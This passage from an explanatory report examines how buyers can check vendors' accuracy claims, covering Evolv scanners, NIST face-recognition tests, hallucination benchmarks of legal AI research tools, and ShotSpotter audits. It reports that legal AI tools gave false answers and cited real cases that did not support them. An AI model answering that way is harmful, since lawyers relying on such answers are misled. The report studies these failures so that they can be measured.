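If each knife counts as one alert, 12 of the 130 alerts (9%) were correct. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal. In CBS News' *NYC's subway weapons scanning pilot program "objectively a failure," critics say*, a Legal Aid Society lawyer infers from the lack of arrests that the knives were legal. If so, none of the alerts found an illegal weapon.

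The trial couldn't show how many weapons the scanners missed, because a missed weapon sets off no alarm and so prompts no search. The police also didn't report how many officers the scanners needed, how long each scan took or how many riders refused. A police spokesperson pointed out that no shootings had happened at the stations with scanners, but subway shootings are so rare that 20 stations would probably have gone 30 days without one anyway. Still, the trial cost the city nothing, and the police had signed no contract with Evolv when they published the results.

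Schools can have far more false alarms. In Dorchester County, Maryland, scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. About one alert in 270 was correct. The scanners flagged 23% of scans there, compared with 5% in the subway, probably in part because students carry laptops and large school supplies.

Cera and Koppelman report these figures in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, using records they obtained. The article also quotes several satisfied customers, including a security director who values the scanner because it shows where on the body an object is, while a metal detector "just beeps". An investment fund affiliated with the publisher held Evolv shares, which is a reason to give more weight to the article's unfavourable figures than to its praise.

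### The FTC settlement

The FTC filed a complaint against Evolv on 26 November 2024, together with a settlement the company had already signed. The first count covered Evolv's performance claims. The FTC alleged that the scanners had failed to detect weapons in schools while flagging harmless items. It said that after the Utica stabbing, officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons set off an alarm, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

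The FTC also challenged Evolv's marketing of its scanner as AI. Inside Global Tech quotes the complaint's allegation that the company made "a very deliberate choice" to present it that way. The FTC called the contrast with metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction".

The second count concerned the NCS4 test. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had called the test fully independent without disclosing that the company had helped design it, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and had sponsored the luncheons. All of this was in the documents IPVM had published two years earlier.

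A court entered the order on 5 December 2024. The terms, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bar Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them. Evolv may still make claims it can support, although EFF describes the order as a complete ban on such claims. The company paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

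Some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. Holyoak (2024) explains in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that these contracts ran for several years and had no way out, though she doubted that the FTC had the power to create one. The offer covered schools that signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. Utica's board bought its scanners in March 2022, so the district may have missed the window by weeks.

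The order also excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, added more after an initial period, or run a pilot of at least 30 days. The FTC presumably reasoned that these buyers had seen for themselves how the product worked. But an ordinary pilot mostly reveals false alarms, because a missed knife leaves no record unless the school is sending test weapons through the scanner.

Sixty-five customers qualified. Their 237 scanners were about 4% of the 5,323 Evolv had installed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). Five of the 65 cancelled, giving up 24 scanners, and four others bought more. Evolv (2025) presented the result as a sign of how much schools value the product, and many probably do. But a school that cancelled had to find, pay for and staff a replacement, and even the five that left asked to keep their scanners until the end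 of the school year. The schools that stayed already relied on the system, so their decision is weak evidence that it detects weapons well.

Evolv maintains that the case concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC did not challenge the scanner's fundamental effectiveness. But the FTC's complaint alleged that the scanner failed to detect weapons in schools, which is hard to reconcile with Evolv's account. Evolv disclosed in *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual filing for 2024, that investors were also suing it over statements about its products' effectiveness and that securities regulators were investigating its marketing.

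The company still grew. MarketBeat reports that its revenue rose 40% in 2025, to $145.9 million, and that it had installed more than 8,000 systems. It gained another 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

| Date | Event | Approximate time until the settlement |
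|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Evolv's scanners are in use | 5 years |
| October 2021 | NCS4's evaluators record the missed knives | 3 years 1 month |
| March 2022 | NCS4 publishes the score of 2.84 | 2 years 8 months |
| October 2022 | A student is stabbed in Utica | 2 years 1 month |
| October 2023 | Evolv discloses the FTC's inquiry | 1 year 1 month |

Every school that could cancel under the settlement had signed its contract after NCS4's evaluators recorded the missed knives.

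### Conditions of independence

The evaluators in Columbus found the problem, scored it harshly and asked for buyers to be told. The failure came afterwards, in the arrangements between the tester and the vendor.

| Question | Evolv's test | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Evolv, without public disclosure | Anyone, if the fee is disclosed and does not depend on the result |
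| Who chooses the test items? | Evolv drafted the criteria | The tester or buyers, working from the vendor's advertised claims |
| Who may edit? | Evolv proposed deletions, and NCS4 left out the findings | The tester alone, with the vendor's objections printed beside the results |
| Who may publish? | NCS4, but without the detailed results | The tester, by a date set before the test |
| Who sees the full report? | Customers who asked Evolv for it | Any genuine buyer, directly from the tester |

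Evolv's influence over the report probably mattered more than its payment. If a public agency had paid NCS4 but Evolv had kept the same influence, buyers would still have seen only the 2.84. If Evolv had paid the $20,000 under a contract that let NCS4 publish overall detection rates without Evolv's approval, buyers would have learned in March 2022 that the scanner caught 58% of large knives.

Payment still matters, because a tester that wants more work from the vendor has a reason not to insist on such a contract. The vendor can also commission several tests and publish only the most favorable result, unless the testers announce each test before it begins.

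Evolv's best argument for secrecy is that a detailed report could help someone smuggle in a weapon. This is a good reason to withhold results for particular items, but not the overall rate, which doesn't reveal which knives get through. BBC News made the same distinction when it published the 42% but withheld the types of knife. Complete secrecy leaves buyers with no test results to judge by. Evolv told the BBC that a UK government security body had also tested its scanner, but the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny it.

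A school can also produce some independent evidence itself. The safety director of Madera Unified School District told Cera and Koppelman that he did not take Evolv's word about the scanner and had law enforcement professionals carry a wide range of weapons through it. He was satisfied with the results, though the article gives no counts. By the formula behind the rule of three, 29 varied walkthroughs without a miss would put the miss rate for weapons like those tested below 10%.

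## What do outsiders learn by giving every vendor the same test?

Evolv drafted the criteria for its own test, so a school could not fairly compare Evolv's score with another scanner's. In a comparative test, an outsider gives several products the same cases under the same conditions. Buyers can then see which product makes the fewest mistakes and whether any of them works as advertised. NIST, the US standards institute, has long tested face recognition this way. Comparative tests of legal research software are newer and have had more problems.

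### How NIST tests face recognition

To take part, a vendor signs an agreement, fits its software to a standard interface, encrypts the software and sends it to NIST, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) explains. Entry is free, and NIST runs the software itself on photographs that include mugshots, visa pictures and images from border kiosks. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, points out that vendors cannot train their software on these pictures because they are not public.

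NIST receives the software as a "black box" and measures only its output. It publishes each result beside the developer's name. The main test stays open indefinitely, and vendors can usually submit a new version every four months, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Vendors' advertisements may call the programme FRVT, its old name, or FRTE, its current one.

The simplest task is verification, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the software accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. In medical testing, the false match rate would be called 1 minus the specificity, and the false non-match rate 1 minus the sensitivity.

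A stricter matching threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more genuine ones, so NIST compares products at the same false match rate. For border photographs, it sets that rate at one in a million and measures how often each product fails to match two photographs of the same person.

More than 350 algorithms have entered the verification test. In March 2026 the most accurate included those from QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A newcomer, Iris ID, ranked 112th in its best category, where it rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs. A low rank can therefore reflect a small difference in accuracy, which may or may not matter to the buyer. At that rate, a gate that checks 10,000 travellers a day would stop 108 of them for a manual check.

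The other main task is identification, in which the software searches a database for a face. In one such test in July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. The company says it came first in most scenarios, including every type of mugshot search, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). Verification alone has six scenarios, according to Neurotechnology, another vendor, so several companies can truthfully claim first place, and a buyer needs to know which scenario each claim refers to.

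### From the laboratory to a police search

A police force that buys the top-ranked product may still get poor results. One reason is the number of comparisons. If software wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million, searching a database of a million mugshots will produce one false match on average. Treating the comparisons as independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

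A threshold that works well at a passport gate is therefore too loose for a large search, and NIST tests the two tasks separately.

The person in the picture may also not be in the database. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches, and the suspect is in its database in 400 of them. If the force sets the software to return the closest face every time, at least 600 of the top candidates will be the wrong person, even if the software finds every suspect who is in the database. Requiring a minimum similarity score would remove many of these false leads, but would also lose some real ones.

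Accuracy also depends on picture quality. People usually pose for mugshots and visa photographs, while a still from a shop's camera may show a small, blurred face from above. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, a 2019 report on identification, gives results for algorithms tested on frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and "wild" images taken in uncontrolled conditions. A police force should look for results on the pictures most like its own instead of relying on the mugshot ranking.

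An average can also hide differences between groups of people. NIST has measured such differences in nearly 200 algorithms, using more than 18 million images. If software wrongly matched people in one group ten times as often as average, innocent people in that group would face ten times as many false leads.

Finally, the police may be buying a different version of the software from the one NIST tested. The 2019 report describes the submissions as prototypes from vendors' laboratories, and versions can differ a good deal. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one company's new version rose from 289th to 178th in a single category. The identification test also leaves out the officer who reviews the candidates. An officer might reject a bad match, or might accept it because the computer suggested it. Measuring the officer's effect would require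 testing officers and software together.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, launched AI research tools in late 2023 and early 2024. The tools answer lawyers' typed questions in writing and cite sources. General chatbots had already embarrassed lawyers by inventing cases, a fault known as hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". That method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a legal database and then has a language model write an answer from the documents it finds.

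Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions before the test so they could not later drop the ones the products answered well. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

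The researchers pasted the questions into each product by hand and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly sourced. Correct answers without sources counted as incomplete, as did refusals. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

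| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a full answer. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general model that the researchers ran without a legal database, so retrieval probably helped, though it did not eliminate hallucinations.

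Answer length explains some of the difference in hallucination rates between the two leading products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and longer answers have more chances for error. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, it would have hallucinated in roughly 26% of its answers instead of 17%.

Whether a tool is "hallucination-free" also depends on what the term means. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. The citation linked to a real document, so LexisNexis's claim about linked citations was narrowly true, but the answer was false. This kind of error may be harder to catch than an invented case because the lawyer has to read the source to notice it.

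### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's own practice guides. Thomson Reuters replied that this was the wrong tool for researching case law, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" remark was about the company's other tool, AI-Assisted Research.

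Both objections were fair, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the tool it recommended. It granted access after the study came out, and the researchers then ran the same questions on that tool. The recommended tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the one the company had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed accuracy of about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company also suggested that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues agree that they chose hard questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use.

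The 90% and 42% accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the researchers did not count incomplete answers as accurate. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues instead compare the company's 10% error rate with the 33% hallucination rate. They think the choice of questions may explain the gap, but say nobody can tell without knowing how the company built its test.

Even the company's own figure of one wrong answer in ten conflicts with its advertised "nearly zero". The claim might be accurate if it covered only invented cases. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, written for Thomson Reuters, Dahn (2024) later proposed dropping the word "hallucination" because people often use it to mean only fabrication. But a lawyer who relies on a false account of a real case has much the same problem as one who relies on an invented case.

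LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the faults. The researchers had finished testing its product that month. Their 17% hallucination rate describes a product that LexisNexis was already replacing when the study appeared, and the upgrade may have lowered that rate.

### Newer tests and missing vendors

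Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, has run the main successors to the Stanford study. Its first report, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents, and tested products from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow. LexisNexis withdrew its product after an initial evaluation, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

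In October 2025 Vals AI published a test of legal research in *VLAIR*. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI, and at least two evaluators scored each response without knowing who or what had written it.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
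| Lawyers | 71% |

With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a 95% range of about 74% to 85%, which is too wide to rank the four products. The results do suggest that a law firm would gain little accuracy by paying for a specialist tool. The specialist tools averaged 76% on source quality, compared with 70% for ChatGPT. The lawyers' lower score may partly reflect their shorter answers, which could leave out points that the model answers included.

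The three largest legal research companies are missing from these results. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test did not suit enterprise tools. Vals AI allows any vendor to withdraw at that stage, and it discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

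Letting vendors withdraw their products can distort the results even if every published score is correct. Suppose ten products would each answer 75% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, luck would typically move a score by about three points. If every product that scored below 75% withdrew, the rest would average more than 77%, making the products look better than they are. Vals AI could reduce this problem by naming every vendor that withdraws after seeing its score.

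The newest results, dated 17 August 2026, come from Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tested general AI models that Vals AI had equipped with search tools. Lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points each answer must contain, about nine on average. Claude Opus 5 led with 91% of the available points, but it included every required point in only 55% of its answers. These figures are compatible because a model that independently got each of nine points right 91% of the time would get all nine right only about 43% of the time. Vals AI prefers the stricter measure because an answer that looks sound but omits something critical can mislead a lawyer more than an obviously wrong one.

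Claude Fable 5 came second with 49.5%. Vals AI calls the leader "meaningfully" best, but on 208 questions the gap is 12 answers, which could be due to chance. A law firm also can't learn from this test how well Lexis+ AI or Westlaw works today, because a product's performance depends on its database and search as well as on the model inside it.

### What makes a common test work

The four sets of tests differ in ways that affect how much a buyer can learn.

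| Test | What the testers examine | Who can see the test items | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Software that vendors submit | NIST | Continuously |
| Stanford, 2024 | Products on sale | The public, after the test | A second round added one product |
| Vals AI, October 2025 | Products whose vendors agree | Vendors, once the test begins; some samples are public | One round |
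| Vals AI, August 2026 | General AI models | Vals AI, except for five public samples and 200 licensed questions outside the scored test | Updated as models appear |

NIST has two advantages that are hard to copy. It already knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can score millions of comparisons. It also runs the software on its own machines, so vendors never receive the pictures. Legal research tools usually run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor receives every question a tester asks and could fix those particular answers without otherwise improving the product.

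Legal answers also take more work to grade. In the October 2025 test, two evaluators had to assess each of 1,000 answers. At 15 minutes per assessment, that would take 500 hours. The results appeared three months after Vals AI collected the answers, and vendors might have changed their products by then. For its 2026 test, Vals AI used a language model to grade the answers. The model agreed with the majority of three human experts 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the average individual expert. Repeating the test now takes much less work, though the grading model may miss some of the same things as the models it grades.

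Keeping test questions secret also has a drawback. Guha and colleagues explain that publishing the questions lets others check a test but also lets vendors train on them. Academics usually have to publish their data, which makes a test hard to reuse, and journal editors have little interest in the fifth round of the same study. A tester can compromise, as Vals AI has, by releasing a few examples and keeping the scored questions private.

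A test that every vendor passes doesn't help either. Paxton AI, a legal software company, advertised accuracy above 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha and colleagues, the task was so easy that programs that only count words score almost perfectly on it.

### Contracts that forbid testing

Some vendors restrict testing through their licences. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access, which is partly why the Stanford researchers pasted in every question by hand and kept their test small. Access to newer products, such as Harvey, was even more restricted.

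*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a start-up that offered its AI platform to a prominent law school. The licence barred the school from conducting any "test or review" of the system, though the school had its own experts on AI governance. The company removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard wording that nobody at the company cared much about, in which case other customers who noticed it before signing could have it removed by asking.

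A clause like this harms other buyers as well. A law firm that cannot test the product has only the vendor's figures, and if a firm may test but not publish, the next customer has to repeat the testing. Federal agencies are better protected because, according to Ho and colleagues, a ban on testing a high-stakes system would conflict with the government's procurement rules.

### Do buyers use the results?

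Plenty of evidence shows that vendors use comparative tests. IDEMIA announces its NIST rankings, and Thomson Reuters cites the February 2025 Vals AI study in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, a page aimed at law firms. Thomson Reuters stayed out of the October study and later promoted results from its own benchmark. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed the company's product on 50 of that benchmark's tasks. Such a test may be done carefully, but the vendor chooses the tasks.

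There is much less evidence that buyers act on the results. Six law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, helped Vals AI build its research test, so some large customers think the information is worth their time. Thomson Reuters says many customers ran side-by-side tests and chose Westlaw, but it gives no numbers. Ho and colleagues cite public reporting that one leading firm spent more than a year piloting a legal assistant without rigorously measuring whether it raised productivity.

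Buyers may use test results more than the public record suggests. Guha and colleagues point out that law firms compete, so a firm that finds a better tool has a reason to keep quiet about it. Because of this secrecy, smaller firms depend on public tests that the largest vendors can avoid. Large customers could change this by refusing to renew a contract unless the vendor enters the next independent test and agrees in advance to let the results be published.

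## Can public auditors catch a false claim after a system is installed?

A city that has installed a system has records of what happened after each alert, which is evidence no laboratory test can provide. Public auditors have a legal right to read those records, and several have used that right to examine ShotSpotter, a product that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. Its maker, also called ShotSpotter, changed its name to SoundThinking in 2023.

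### How ShotSpotter works

A network of microphones detects loud bangs across a neighbourhood. Software picks out the ones that resemble gunshots and calculates where each came from, using the times and angles at which the sound reached several microphones. An employee at a review centre then listens to the recording, studies the sound wave and either dismisses the noise or alerts the police. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds. Reviewers are responsible for filtering out fireworks, which sound much like gunfire.

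SoundThinking claims that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. It commissioned the consultancy Edgeworth Economics to check these figures. The resulting *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) covers 270,367 alerts from 2022 and puts accuracy at 97.63% and false alerts at 0.36%.

Both figures depend on complaints. An alert counts as false only if the police report it to the company and the company agrees after reviewing the recording. The same rule applies to shootings that the system missed or placed more than 25 metres from the true location. If nobody reports a problem, the alert counts as correct. But an officer who finds an empty street usually has nothing to report, because the officer can't tell whether the sound was a gunshot or a firecracker.

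Edgeworth knew that some police forces report few errors, so it recalculated the accuracy figure without them. It also recalculated the figure as if these forces had reported errors at a higher rate, taken from other customers. Accuracy fell by less than 1% each time. These checks can detect underreporting by a few customers, but not underreporting by all of them. If every police force reported only one false alert in ten, the recalculated figure would hardly differ from the original.

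### What the auditors found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding those raises the share to 10.9%. Even if all of them had turned up evidence of a gun crime, the share would be only 26%.

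The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, sampled eight months from 2022 and 2023 and found that between 8% and 20% of each month's alerts were confirmed as shootings. The auditors looked most closely at June 2023, when police responded to 940 alerts.

- Police confirmed 122 shootings (13%), using evidence such as shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a call to 911, the US emergency number.
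- They judged 47 alerts (5%) unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers.
- They could not confirm the other 771 (82%) either way.

Officers spent about 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, or twice that if they worked in pairs.

The system did help police arrive sooner. They reached the scene an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. Public data had suggested an advantage of about five minutes, but those data compared ShotSpotter alerts with all critical 911 calls, including burglaries. The police objected that people often hesitate before calling 911, but ShotSpotter also takes an average of 43 seconds after the bang to send an alert. If callers take 43 seconds too, the advantage is 1 minute 38 seconds, and if they take longer, it is larger.

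Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. These 33 shootings, about one in every 28 alerts, are the best evidence in ShotSpotter's favour, because the police might otherwise never have known about them.

### A contract that rewards false alarms

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers. The city measures this as follows:

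performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

False alarms raise this score, because the formula counts every alert as a success. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 270 ÷ 300, or 90%.

The formula also counts every alert, whether or not the police confirm a shooting, but counts a missed shooting only if they confirm it. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or dismissed shootings, which gives a score of 88%. If 17% of those alerts led to confirmed shootings, roughly the city's long-run average, ShotSpotter would have caught 258 of 471 confirmed shootings, or 55%.

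ShotSpotter missed its 90% target in Manhattan in eight months of 2022, which the company blamed on background noise and dense buildings. If the system misses the target in a borough in two months of a quarter, the contract gives the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. New York received credits for two quarters that year, and by early 2023 every borough was above 90%. The penalty may have encouraged the company to move and replace sensors, but it gave it no reason to reduce false alarms.

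### How 97% and 13% can both be correct

Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts, with outcomes in roughly the proportions New York recorded. Police find evidence of gunfire after 130, establish another cause for 50 and find nothing after 820. They report 20 missed shootings to the company but only 4 of the 50 false alarms, and the company accepts all 24 reports. The first row of the table uses a simplified version of the company's method.

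| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the record is free of errors that the company accepted? | 996 ÷ 1,020 | 97.6% |
| What is the score under New York's formula? | 1,000 ÷ 1,020 | 98% |
| How many confirmed shootings set off an alert? | 130 ÷ 150 | 87% |
| After how many alerts did police find evidence of gunfire? | 130 ÷ 1,000 | 13% |
| How many alerts did police trace to something else? | 50 ÷ 1,000 | 5% |

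None of these is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were really gunfire. That share could be anywhere from 13%, if all the unconfirmed alerts were false, to 95%, if they were all real.

### Is an unconfirmed alert a false alarm?

SoundThinking called it a "perilous assumption" to treat unconfirmed alerts as false, because people who fire guns leave the scene and often pick up their casings. This is a fair objection. Revolvers don't eject casings, and a bullet fired into the air may leave no trace nearby. Brad Lander, then the New York City comptroller, ignored the difference between unconfirmed and false alerts when he said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that "false positives" sent officers out nearly 87% of the time. His auditors had shown only that 87% of alerts in June 2023 were unconfirmed or unfounded.

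But even if all 771 unconfirmed alerts in June 2023 were real gunfire, the police traced 5% of alerts to something else, ten times the false positive rate that SoundThinking claims. One month in one city can't disprove a national average, but it suggests that the company's count leaves out many known false alarms.

Holiday alerts provide another test. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defender organisation that opposes ShotSpotter, obtained New York police records of 75,266 alerts from 2015 to 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57% of them. Alerts rose by at least 175% around New Year's Eve and at least 200% around the Fourth of July, while the share that police confirmed fell. Fireworks would produce this pattern. Celebratory gunfire could also explain some of it, since shots into the air rarely leave a victim, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

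SoundThinking also cites a Brookings Institution finding that residents fail to report more than 80% of gunshots to 911. If so, the lack of a 911 call doesn't show that an alert was false. However, the researchers used ShotSpotter data to estimate the amount of gunfire, so any false alerts would look like unreported shootings. The finding therefore cannot independently show that the alerts are real.

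The strongest evidence in the company's favour comes from Pittsburgh, where auditors compared alerts with 911 calls. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) rates 63% of alerts and 61% of calls as "productive", a generous measure that includes cases officers closed as needing no report. 16% of alerts and 14% of calls led to a written report, and officers marked 25% and 24% as unfounded. A low confirmation rate may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to confirm any report of gunfire. New York's auditors gave no confirmation rate for 911 calls, so their 13% has no baseline. Even so, the claim that alerts are about as reliable as 911 calls is much weaker than the claim of 97% accuracy.

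### What cities did next

Accurate alerts may not reduce crime. In the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024), the criminologist Eric Piza discusses his study of Chicago and Kansas City, which found no fall in gun crime and no rise in arrests or convictions for it. *Shootings, seizures, and speed* (2025) reports better results in Columbia, South Carolina, where police recorded more shootings and seized more guns in the areas with sensors. The seized guns are solid evidence, but the extra shootings are ambiguous because false alarms can also raise the recorded number. In Pittsburgh, police arrived faster, but TribLive reports no surge in arrests or significant fall in gun incidents.

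In February 2024, two and a half years after the Inspector General's report, Chicago announced that it would drop ShotSpotter. The city is still seeking similar technology. On 18 November 2026, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

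Other cities have kept ShotSpotter. In February 2025, New York renewed its contract for three years at about $21.8 million (SoundThinking, 2025). Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to renew for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the system was still running in August 2026 although the contract had expired, and the city was negotiating with the company (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026).

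Phoenix uses FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter, and voted on 2 December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million on it over five years. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that an internal police evaluation found response times had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas covered. A police commander also said crime had fallen there, but acknowledged that too many other things had changed to credit FireFLY. Most published evaluations concern ShotSpotter, so Phoenix has even less outside evidence for judging its system.

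### What auditors can and cannot do

Auditors can see records that customers in other cities, journalists and academics could not demand on the same terms. New York's police had tracked confirmed alerts since 2015 without publishing the results, and BDS obtained the full dataset through a public records request only after the comptroller's audit. The auditors could also read the contract and invoices, which showed them that the performance target did not count false alarms.

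Public auditors work slowly, however. New York's auditors gave the police a draft in November 2023, revised it the following May and published it in June 2024, a year after the period they studied had ended. By then, the police had paid the company $45.4 million. Chicago's report appeared eight months after the city had extended a $33 million contract. By comparison, Ontario's audit of AI scribes came about a year after the province approved them.

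Auditors also usually cannot cancel a contract. Chicago's Inspector General made no recommendations. New York's auditors advised the police not to renew without a fuller evaluation, but the police replied that there was no time for one, although the contract had almost six months left. In February 2025 the comptroller refused to register the renewal, saying it improperly added an option for a fourth year. The comptroller could not refuse because of the audit's findings, since the power to refuse registration covers only procedure. SoundThinking announced the completed renewal 13 days later.

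### Contract terms that make an audit possible

Some cities' records don't allow auditors to measure a system's accuracy. Fayetteville, North Carolina, hired researchers at Duke University to evaluate its first 18 months with ShotSpotter. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) found that police responded faster to alerts than to 911 calls. But the records had no field showing whether officers had confirmed gunfire, and no outcomes for incidents that only a 911 caller had reported. So the researchers could not judge how accurate ShotSpotter was, or whether it was more accurate than 911 callers.

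A city can avoid this by deciding what to log before the system goes live. For each alert and each 911 call about gunfire, it needs:

- one event number that links the alert, any 911 calls and all later reports
- the times when police received it, arrived and finished searching
- an outcome from a fixed list: gunfire confirmed, another cause confirmed, nothing found, or no search made
- the evidence for that outcome, and any later change to it

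The last item would address the New York police's complaint that investigators sometimes confirm a shooting days later. The event number matters because New York's auditors had to match two databases by hand to work out how long officers spent on alerts. The city should also keep its own copy of the records. Pittsburgh's contract lets the company delete data after two years, but the police there keep a longer history themselves.

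The contract should then set separate targets for missed shootings and false alarms. To track missed shootings, the city could calculate the share of confirmed shootings in the area that set off an alert, so that extra alerts about fireworks would no longer improve the result. To limit false alarms, it could cap the share of alerts that police trace to another cause. The city, not the vendor, should decide which alerts count as errors, and an outside referee should settle disputes.

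Unconfirmed alerts would remain a problem under any of these terms, and a target based on them could punish the vendor for a poor police search. A city could learn more by sending a second team to search thoroughly after a random sample of alerts. It could also set off fireworks at times unknown to the company's reviewers and count how many lead to an alert. It could test for misses in the same way, using controlled gunfire at a safe site.

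Finally, the contract should require the city to publish the results at least six months before any decision to renew or extend, and should let the city leave without penalty if the system misses either target. Auditors would then only need to check figures the police had already compiled, and the council would have the results before it voted.

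## What can consumer-protection law do about false AI claims?

A consumer-protection agency can order a vendor to stop advertising false figures, which helps every buyer at once. A city's auditor can criticise the figures but usually has no power over the vendor. The main consumer-protection agency in the United States is the FTC, which settled with Evolv over claims about its weapons scanners. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

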